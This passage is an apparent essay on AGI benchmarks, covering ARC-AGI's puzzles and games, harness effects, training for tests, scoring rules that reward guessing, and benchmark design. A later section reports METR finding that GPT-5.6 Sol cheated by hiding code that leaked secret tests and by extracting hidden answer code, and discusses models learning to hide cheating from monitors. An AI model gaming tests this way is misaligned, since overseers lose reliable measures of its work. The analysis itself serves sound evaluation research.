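Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences. One system might fail only the hardest tasks, while another with the same average fails easy ones at random. They therefore also measure how widely a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and count a system with a smaller spread as more general. Suppose system X solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, while system Y solves half of the tasks at each level up to 10. By their formula, X is twice as general as Y,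 which seems right because people can rely on X within its limits.

System Z solves every task up to difficulty 10. It can do everything X can and much more, but its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulty, so the formula gives X a generality score about 2.8 times as high as Z's. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing systems with similar overall success.

Dropping the word "intelligence" removes premise 6, because a tester who samples the whole range of tasks no longer has to infer one ability from another. But the tester still needs correct answers, new questions and a representative sample. The tester also has to decide how often each task should appear, and that decision, like the choice of a definition of AGI, could favour system A or system B.

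## The ARC-AGI tests as a case study

Because testers can't sample every task people might want a system to do, they may test its ability to learn instead, in the hope that a good learner will manage the rest. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt at this. François Chollet released the first set in 2019 with the paper that defined intelligence as learning efficiency. He and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which runs contests on the puzzles and makes new versions.

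Chollet designed the puzzles so that stored skill would be of little use. If scaled language models had plenty of skill but couldn't learn efficiently, they should have kept failing puzzles that ordinary people solve, and for a while they did. The best systems took about five years to do well on version 1, about one year on version 2 and just over five months on version 3. People disagree about whether the models acquired the ability to learn efficiently or the tests stopped measuring it.

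### Two versions with coloured grids

A version 1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and then a single grid whose partner is missing. For example, the first grid of each pair might contain several scattered shapes and the second only the largest. The solver has to work out the rule (remove everything except the largest shape) and fill in the missing grid cell by cell. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives this rule as an example, along with moving objects as if gravity were pulling them.

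Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help with new puzzles. The solver needs only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and small numbers, which children usually have by the age of four. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Developers had scaled up pretraining enormously in between, so the small gain was good evidence that pretraining alone doesn't produce an efficient learner.

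In March 2025 ARC Prize released version 2, which kept the format but required several steps of reasoning per puzzle. For example, a puzzle might show a row of small shapes, red with one hole and blue with two, above larger grey shapes. The solver would have to notice that the small shapes are a key matching colours to numbers of holes, and then use it to recolour every grey shape. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for version 1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The models that eWeek lists scored between 0% and 1.3% at launch.

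### How models caught up

In 2024 contestants used test-time training, in which they trained a network further on the example pairs of each puzzle it had to solve. They often added variants of these pairs with rotated grids or swapped colours. Test-time training raised the best contest score on version 1 to 53.5%.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on version 1 within ARC Prize's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase", though he noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. The gain came from reasoning training, since o3 had the same base model as GPT-4o. ARC Prize (2025) claims that version 1 was the only benchmark to show exactly when AI moved beyond memorization. The organisation has an interest in that claim, but few other tests showed such a sudden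 change.

The third method was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the example pairs and revises it. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score on version 2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In February 2026 Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for much longer.

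Much smaller systems also did well on version 1. Researchers at Cognizant trained a network with 75 million parameters only on ARC puzzles, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation set. Training and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The network can't hold a conversation or write a program. Its score is close to o3's, although o3 was tested on private puzzles. A high score on version 1 is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence unless the tester knows how the system was trained.

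### Overfitting of unknown size

ARC Prize used private puzzles for official scores to keep models from memorising the answers. In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues conceded that this was no longer enough. A reasoning model can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those it has seen. If it has trained on many public puzzles and the private ones are similar, it can do well on them without learning much during the test.

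Their evidence was a passage of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. ARC Prize had given the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. As with GPT-4 and the missing exam options, this doesn't show how much the exposure helped. Chollet and colleagues think it did help, but they say they can't quantify the effect or tell whether developers intended it.

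*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could deliberately train a model for the test. The model invents new puzzles, solves them and checks its solutions, and the developer trains it on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this would cover most kinds of puzzle a test could contain. The private puzzles would still be new, but their generalization difficulty would be close to zero.

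### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the necessary information at once, as AI Engineer points out in its notes on a 2025 talk by Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president. Version 3, released in March 2026, therefore consists of small games in which the player must act to find the information.

In one of the public games, cd82, the player controls a container and can see a target pattern in the top left corner. One button turns the container and another dips it in paint. To win, the player has to turn the container before dipping it so that the paint reproduces the target. A newcomer gets no instructions, only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a few unlabelled actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games wait for the player to move, so reflexes don't matter. Later levels combine rules the player learned in earlier ones.

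ARC Prize made 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for contests. To avoid the earlier problem, the designers made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them. They also compared the games for similarity. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

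ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person can't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human figure, but some people clearly gave up on games that others finished.

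### The scoring rule

Version 3 scores how efficiently a player acts. For each level a system completes,

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed that level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think as long as it likes between them. Suppose the human figure is 10:

| System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
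| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row is the paper's own example, but it can't occur in an official test. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median number of actions, so a system that needed 100 actions would score zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15, so a system that matches human efficiency on the first three levels and completes no others scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A system can earn a little extra for beating human efficiency on a level, but this can't make up for levels it never completes. The final score is the average over all games.

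The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best of the ten players. Systems originally got no extra credit for beating that player. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% under the old rule to 0.50% under the new one, the best score of any model at release. In five-level games, a model could score 0.5% by completing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about 4 of the 55 games.

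### How the early models failed

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why the scores were so low, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of the models' games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

- **Noticing an effect without working out the rule.** In cd82, Opus had found the button that turns the container by its fourth step and seen the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan.
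- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** The models took unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout because of some visual resemblance, and then wasted actions on moves that would make sense only there.
- **Winning a level for the wrong reason.** In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus held on to a version of its mistaken theory and never recovered.

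The two models also failed differently. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but kept considering others. AI agents first analysed the failures by comparing each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special mode that made it describe its thinking, so they may not exactly match its behaviour in the official test.

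These failures fit the critics' account of language models well. Opus and GPT-5.5 knew about a great many games, and in these cases that knowledge hindered them in learning a new one.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Harness | Score on the private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
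| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a very large increase. Many reports instead compare GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but those scores come from different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

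OpenAI had investigated the harness in July because it was puzzled that Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It found two causes. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from the record of moves and its own brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so Sol lost part of that record.

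OpenAI switched on two settings it normally uses in its products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this score with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison favours Sol because its score comes from the easier public games.

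Chollet responded that developers may not use a harness made for the benchmark, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report them clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results for both its Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter, which uses the provider's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at every level of reasoning effort, including these:

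| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, perhaps because Astra had to use much of its reasoning there to recover what it had already worked out. In the bottom row, the model did no private reasoning, so the adapter had none to keep, yet it still raised the score by over 60 points. Most of that gain presumably came from better handling of the long record of moves.

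### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model infers how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

The comparison favors Astra somewhat more than it appears to. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using fewer actions, and people often find it easier to press a button and see what happens than to work out the result beforehand. Some of their extra actions were probably experiments they could have done without. However, the human median excludes everyone who failed the level, which makes it harder to beat.

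Astra was also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game plus the bonus. The expense matters to a business, but it matters less under Chollet's definition, which leaves out the cost of computation.

### The notes Astra wrote

The notes that Astra chose to keep under the Standard harness help explain how it avoided the earlier models' mistakes. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for two moving parts, which Astra identified by their colour numbers. Another gives the turn and the player's position, direction and what the player was carrying. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

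In a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules and a model of how the patrols moved. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had gone wrong in ka59 partly because it never checked its predictions against the results.

Astra used these notes and programs to predict what its actions would do, so they are world models in a fairly ordinary sense. LeCun would presumably object that a grid of coloured cells is far simpler than a kitchen.

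### Whether Astra has learned to learn

The simplest explanation is that Astra has the property that Chollet's tests were designed to measure. Without instructions, it did well on private games that differ from the public ones, and it needed less experience than most people. If this explanation is right, the premise that more scale never makes models efficient learners is false, at least for learning within a single task.

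The result supports the broader programme of scaling every stage, but it doesn't follow that larger pretraining runs were enough. Astra came after a year in which OpenAI lowered its models' loss, extended their reinforcement learning and improved how they manage long tasks, and the scores don't show which of these changes mattered.

Astra's parameters also stayed frozen during the test. It learned each game in context and through notes. Successful human attempts at a game typically took about eight minutes. The test doesn't measure whether a system remembers a lesson a month later or keeps improving at a trade, so the results don't answer Patel and Karpathy's complaint about continual learning.

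Results outside games are mixed. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis with realistic tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and law, and a limit of eight hours per task. Astra completed 9.6% of the tasks, and the best model 12%. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered Astra's score, but every model scored zero in law, and SemiAnalysis didn't attribute those zeros to the filters. The results show that learning efficiently in small games isn't enough for most long professional tasks. They don't refute the claim that Astra learns efficiently, because the tasks also require a lot of specialist knowledge.

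### Whether developers trained for this kind of game

Once ARC Prize had published 25 games and the format, a developer could have generated thousands of similar games and trained a model on them. Games with a clear win are well suited to reinforcement learning. If Astra was trained this way, it would resemble system A, with games of this type added to its list of jobs.

ARC Prize's own account of reasoning models makes this plausible. In papers from early 2026, it argues that such models do well only where they have enough knowledge of the field and a way to check answers, and that human reasoning isn't limited in this way. If that account is right, a jump from 0.5% to 62.7% suggests that training included games like these. If it didn't, the account needs revising.

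The official leaderboard is meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the tests, but ARC Prize can't inspect OpenAI's training. It also has to send the test games to the provider's computers, so it calls this set semi-private. An academic panel audits ARC Prize's testing, which is reassuring because five AI laboratories sponsored the development of version 3, but the panel can't check what a model was trained on either.

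The variety of the games counts against this explanation. Practice with one hidden mechanism doesn't directly help with another, so a model that trained on thousands of games would still have to learn something more general, such as how to test one action at a time and drop a theory that fails. That would be a real and useful ability, though it is unclear how far it extends beyond turn-based games on a grid.

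### How much the harness contributed

A harness can supply intelligence that the model lacks. Before version 3's release, researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. But the work the researchers had put into it didn't transfer to another game, where the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

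The two Provider Adapter features that ARC Prize describes store and summarise the model's own work. They contain no advice about the games, which counts against the warnings cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. The features also didn't make every model good at the games, since Sol had both in July and still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

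The adapter mainly supplies memory. Whether that memory counts as part of the system depends on the question being asked. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, and a common harness makes companies' systems easier to compare. But the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, so testing with the adapter seems fairer for comparing AI systems with people.

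### What would separate these explanations

All three could be partly true, and researchers could measure how much each contributes.

To test for practice on similar games, ARC Prize could run Astra on a new, unannounced kind of task, such as unfamiliar office software or a game played through sound. If Astra's score fell sharply while people did about as well as before, Astra had mostly learned the earlier type of game. Using a model that its developer finished before the new format was announced would rule out deliberate preparation.

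An experiment with open-weight models could show how much practice raises scores. Researchers would train one copy of a model on thousands of generated games, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on private games. If cheap training raised the score a lot, every high score on version 3 would be less impressive. If it barely helped, Astra's score would be better evidence of a general ability to learn.

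The harness is the easiest part to study. Testers could switch on one memory setting at a time and give models from different companies equivalent settings. They could also test people under conditions like the Standard harness's by having a different person make each move, with only the record of moves and the previous players' notes. If a chain of people scored much lower than one person playing alone, scores from the Standard harness would understate the ability of any system that normally has a memory.

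### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said people might one day look back on this model as the moment AGI arrived. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When version 3 came out, ARC Prize had said that saturating the test wouldn't be proof of AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

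This is consistent with its definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Grid games test only a small part of those skills, so a high score could not show that a system was AGI, although a low score could show that it wasn't if the harness was fair.

In December 2024, Chollet offered a different test, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He announced this rule in advance and it yields a prediction, which both count against any charge that he is moving the goalposts. If Astra isn't AGI, somebody should be able to build a new test that most people find manageable and Astra fails.

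ARC Prize seems not to have published one by early December 2026, and EconoTimes (2026) was still discussing Astra's September scores in late October. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports plans for yearly versions up to version 5. For the next generation, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most people couldn't pass a demanding test of either ability. If Astra failed such a test, that would show a limit in its abilities, but the test wouldn't meet Chollet's condition that ordinary people find the task easy.

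## How tests steer research and training

ARC Prize makes its tests partly to draw researchers towards problems it thinks they neglect. Other benchmarks also affect what people build, whether or not their makers intend it. Funders and companies favour approaches that score well, developers train models on tasks like those in the tests, and the scoring rule can affect how a model responds to questions it can't answer. Each effect needs a different remedy. For example, keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train on them but doesn't help a promising approach that scores badly at first.

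### How scores attract money

Suppose one approach scores 50 points today and would gain 5 a year with funding, while another scores 10 and would gain 15. If both had funding, the second would catch up after four years. But a funder who gives all the money each year to whichever approach is ahead will never learn this, because the second will stay at 10. Goertzel and Wigmore worried about this for systems with missing parts, but it could happen to any approach that starts with low scores.

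Companies choose between their own projects in a similar way, as OpenAI may have done after GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this a disaster. According to Epoch, OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If the coding results prompted that decision, OpenAI turned away from larger pretraining runs because of them, shortly before its pretraining began to improve again.

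You also offers a simpler explanation. He estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 suitable chips at the start of 2025. The next big step in pretraining would have occupied around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips for experiments and serving customers. Researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance. OpenAI might therefore have made the same choice even if GPT-4.5 had been excellent at coding.

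### Chollet's charge against OpenAI

Chollet made a much broader accusation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that OpenAI's success had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research and had drawn money and attention to language models at the expense of other ideas. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* links the second reason to Chollet's view that language models are a dead end on the way to AGI.

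His complaint about secrecy has held up fairly well. OpenAI's publication of its loss figures in November 2026 was an exception to normal practice, and ARC Prize still can't find out what the company trained Astra on. But some leading developers kept publishing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1, and many other groups built on the method.

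The complaint about money is harder to judge. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for almost three years, and the companies pursuing LeCun's and Silver's ideas raised large sums only in 2026, which supports the complaint. But o3 made its big advance on Chollet's own puzzles six months after the interview, and Astra's near-perfect score with one harness contradicts Afifi-Sabet's claim that no language model has come close to succeeding on ARC-AGI. Language models may also speed up the search for better methods. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI says AI already had meaningful input into the design of its latest models. Investors might never have given LeCun and Silver about a billion dollars each if ChatGPT hadn't convinced them that AI was worth the money.

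The least plausible part of Chollet's claim that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years is the size of the delay. If AGI arrived in 2032, his figure would mean that it would have arrived between 2022 and 2027 without OpenAI, and no rival approach seems to have been anywhere near that. The figure is easier to believe if one expects AGI later, say in 2060, but it still can't be checked, because nobody knows what researchers would have done without ChatGPT. It is quite likely, though, that some other approaches developed more slowly because language models attracted so much of the talent.

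### Practising what a program can check

Developers can turn many benchmarks into training material. For example, a company can collect thousands of software problems like those in SWE-bench and use their automatic tests as the reward in reinforcement learning. Tasks such as comforting a bereaved customer or deciding which product to build are harder to train this way, because no program can reliably tell whether the result was good.

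In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He thought training works best when people agree on what a good solution is and a program can check many attempts quickly. It also helps if the program gives better attempts higher scores, because a model that always scores zero gets no guidance.

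In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI*, Patel considers a similar idea, that AI acquires abilities in the order in which developers can get training data for them. He weighs it against the usual explanation of Moravec's paradox, which is that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around, because those abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Patel mentions the Chinese company Unitree, whose robots walk very well despite the long evolutionary history of walking, because developers can generate plenty of practice in simulation. He had also heard that the main obstacle to more reinforcement learning was a shortage of practice environments, which presumably have to be realistic and hard to cheat in.

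Developers' choice of checkable tasks matters partly because practice on them doesn't improve all other abilities equally. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics hadn't carried their gains over to other areas. They then trained versions of a single model on mathematics alone. Those trained by reinforcement learning generalized well to other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

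Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on 92,000 checkable problems in six areas. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved easily even when the training problems came from other areas, but improvement on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables required training in the same area. The researchers attributed the difference to pretraining data containing much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three areas.

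The choice of practice tasks therefore matters, but less in areas that pretraining has already covered. In unfamiliar areas, the models behaved more like system A from the earlier thought experiment, which needed separate training for each job. Both studies used fairly small models, and Cheng's team tested only areas with checkable answers, so neither study establishes how much a frontier model's practice in coding improves its judgement about what to build.

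People can also easily overestimate how far checkable abilities are ahead. Even if all abilities improved equally fast, people would mostly notice progress in mathematics and coding, because they have few good measures of anything else. Benchmarks aside, companies have reason to concentrate on coding because customers pay for it.

### Points for guessing

On most tests, a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently when they could admit that they don't know. Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. But if each wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing earns

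0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

and the model does better by admitting ignorance. In general, a tester who wants answers only when the model's confidence is above t should deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. For t = 0.75 this is 3 points, although the paper's text gives 2. The table shows the average score from answering, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point off | 3 points off | 9 points off |
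|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing errors can also reverse the ranking of two models. For example, two models might both answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. Without a penalty, the second model wins by 76 to 70, despite giving 24 wrong answers. If each error loses 3 points, its score falls to 4, while the first model still has 70.

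Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that adding a separate test for hallucinations would help much, because a model that learned to admit ignorance would lose points on the others. By contrast, they say, a single test can discourage models from starting answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower their scores on other tests. So they want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, as some school examinations have done. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a knowledge test in late 2025 that deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, so guessing improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%.

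Kalai and colleagues show that hallucinations come from pretraining as well as scoring. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their ratings can reward bluffing even if no benchmark does.

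The proof that guessing maximises the score is simple and correct. But a score changes a model only if developers train on it or use it to choose between versions, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of current models' guessing comes from such training or selection. Researchers could measure this by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and comparing them on new questions.

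### Three results for one model

A scoring rule also has to specify how to treat cheating. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

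| What METR does with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

Under the usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success makes Sol's time horizon more than twenty times as long. METR considers none of these results robust, so it relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that Sol probably wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

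The results differ because each method measures something different. Counting cheating as failure shows how much work the model completes within the rules, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success mixes skill at the task with skill at defeating the test. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

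Scoring cheating as an ordinary failure may not discourage it in training. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 30% of the time, or use a shortcut that always passes the tests but that the developer notices half the time. The shortcut is then rewarded in 50% of attempts, so training will favour it. To prevent this, the developer would have to catch more than 70% of the shortcuts or score cheating lower than honest failure. The same problem arises with guessing, which is worth the risk when a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer.

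If developers train a model against cheating whenever they detect it, they may teach it to cheat in ways they don't notice. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, and says it could become more worried if future models visibly misbehaved much less. It also praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

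A test can also give misleading scores when the model breaks no rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 records of AI agents taking 15 benchmarks and found that shortcuts had greatly inflated some scores. In one task, an agent had to produce an efficient sorting procedure with 60 comparisons. It submitted the best-known solution, which was already public, without any visible search and received full marks. Looking up a known answer is sensible in ordinary work, but the score is little evidence of whether the agent could have found the answer on its own.

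### When a sensible objective leads away from the goal

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that pursuing an ambitious goal can prevent people from reaching it, even if nobody cheats and the measure looks reasonable. The steps that lead to the goal may not resemble it, so a search that keeps only results that look closer to the goal can discard those steps.

Their best-known evidence is an experiment from 2011 in which small neural networks steered simulated robots through a maze. A program kept the more successful networks in each generation, changed them slightly at random, and tested them again. Lehman and Stanley compared two definitions of success. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit, in a straight line. In the other version, called novelty search, its score was

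novelty = average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots

The other robots included current ones and a stored selection of earlier ones. The program gave no credit for approaching the exit but stopped if a robot reached it.

In a moderately difficult maze, goal-directed search and novelty search both found a solution in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about a third as many attempts. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, and the real route first led away from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search, which rewarded progress towards the exit, solved it in only 3, no better than choosing networks at random, which solved it in 4.

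Some advances that helped AI research didn't look like steps towards AGI. Engineers developed graphics chips largely for computer games, and "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, tested it mainly on translation. A committee that funded only whatever looked most like general intelligence might have rejected both. If today's benchmarks measure how close a system seems to AGI rather than whether its approach can lead there, the approach with the highest scores could be a dead end.

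But the objective failed in the maze because it ignored the walls. If the program had measured distance along the corridors, a robot on the correct route would have scored higher even while walking away from the exit, and goal-directed search should have worked much better. So the experiment may support looking for better measures as much as giving up measures. Researchers can also ask why an idea failed and keep working on it despite a low score if they have other reasons to believe in it.

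Novelty search also benefited from the maze being enclosed. A robot can finish in only so many different places, so a program that keeps looking for new ones will eventually try the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could wander off without limit, novelty search did about as badly as goal-directed search. The number of possible AI systems is enormous, and nearly all are useless, so AI research is more like the open maze. Researchers can rule out most of the useless systems in advance, but only by judging what is likely to work.

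The examples from history are ambiguous too. Graphics chips came from engineers who wanted better pictures, and the transformer's inventors reported record scores on standard translation tests. Neither invention came from pursuing novelty for its own sake. These examples show the value of letting people pursue many nearer goals, each with its own measure of success. They are a better argument against judging all AI research by one AGI benchmark than against benchmarks in general.

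### What shared tests have done well

Without shared tests, money tends to go to confident people with impressive demonstrations. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that people working on speech recognition behaved more like mad inventors than scientists. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began requiring the speech recognition groups it funded to run their systems on the same tests. The results showed funders which methods worked and helped researchers see which of their rivals' ideas were worth copying.

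A shared test can also win support for an unfashionable idea. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15% against 26% for the runner-up. Most researchers in the field had preferred to design visual features by hand, and the margin persuaded many of them to change. The contest corrected this mistaken judgement partly because it was a new kind of test, with more than a million images to learn from. Neural networks had done less well on earlier, smaller collections.

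ARC-AGI has done something similar on a smaller scale. Its contests encouraged work on test-time training when most attention was on making models larger. Researchers still adapted language models to its puzzles, though Chollet might have hoped the contests would draw them away from such models. Even so, critics of scaling could no longer complain that nobody was testing how well systems learn something new.

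### Keeping the questions new

Testers most often respond to these problems by hiding questions or replacing them regularly. Shao and colleagues mention LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which add new tasks over time. PYMNTS reports that Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, so that laboratories cannot train on most of the test.

Using new test questions makes it harder to train on the exact ones, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar questions, as ARC Prize found with its private grid puzzles. New questions also don't change the scoring rule, so a benchmark could replace every question each month and still reward guessing.

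A developer who trains for more realistic tests at least trains for something useful. But Shao and colleagues point out that realism also creates more opportunities for shortcuts. An agent that can search the web may find the answer, and one that can edit files may be able to change the program that grades it. They recommend checking whether a score came from the intended ability, and repeating the check whenever the tasks, the harness or the model changes. These checks would also make a benchmark safer to use in training, where a shortcut teaches the model the wrong behavior as well as producing a misleading score.

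### A limit on perplexity

All these remedies assume that developers want higher scores. In a company post of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki instead proposed common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that companies would promise not to cross. Developers would stay within a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and would then agree on the next one. They might get there, for example, by developing a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

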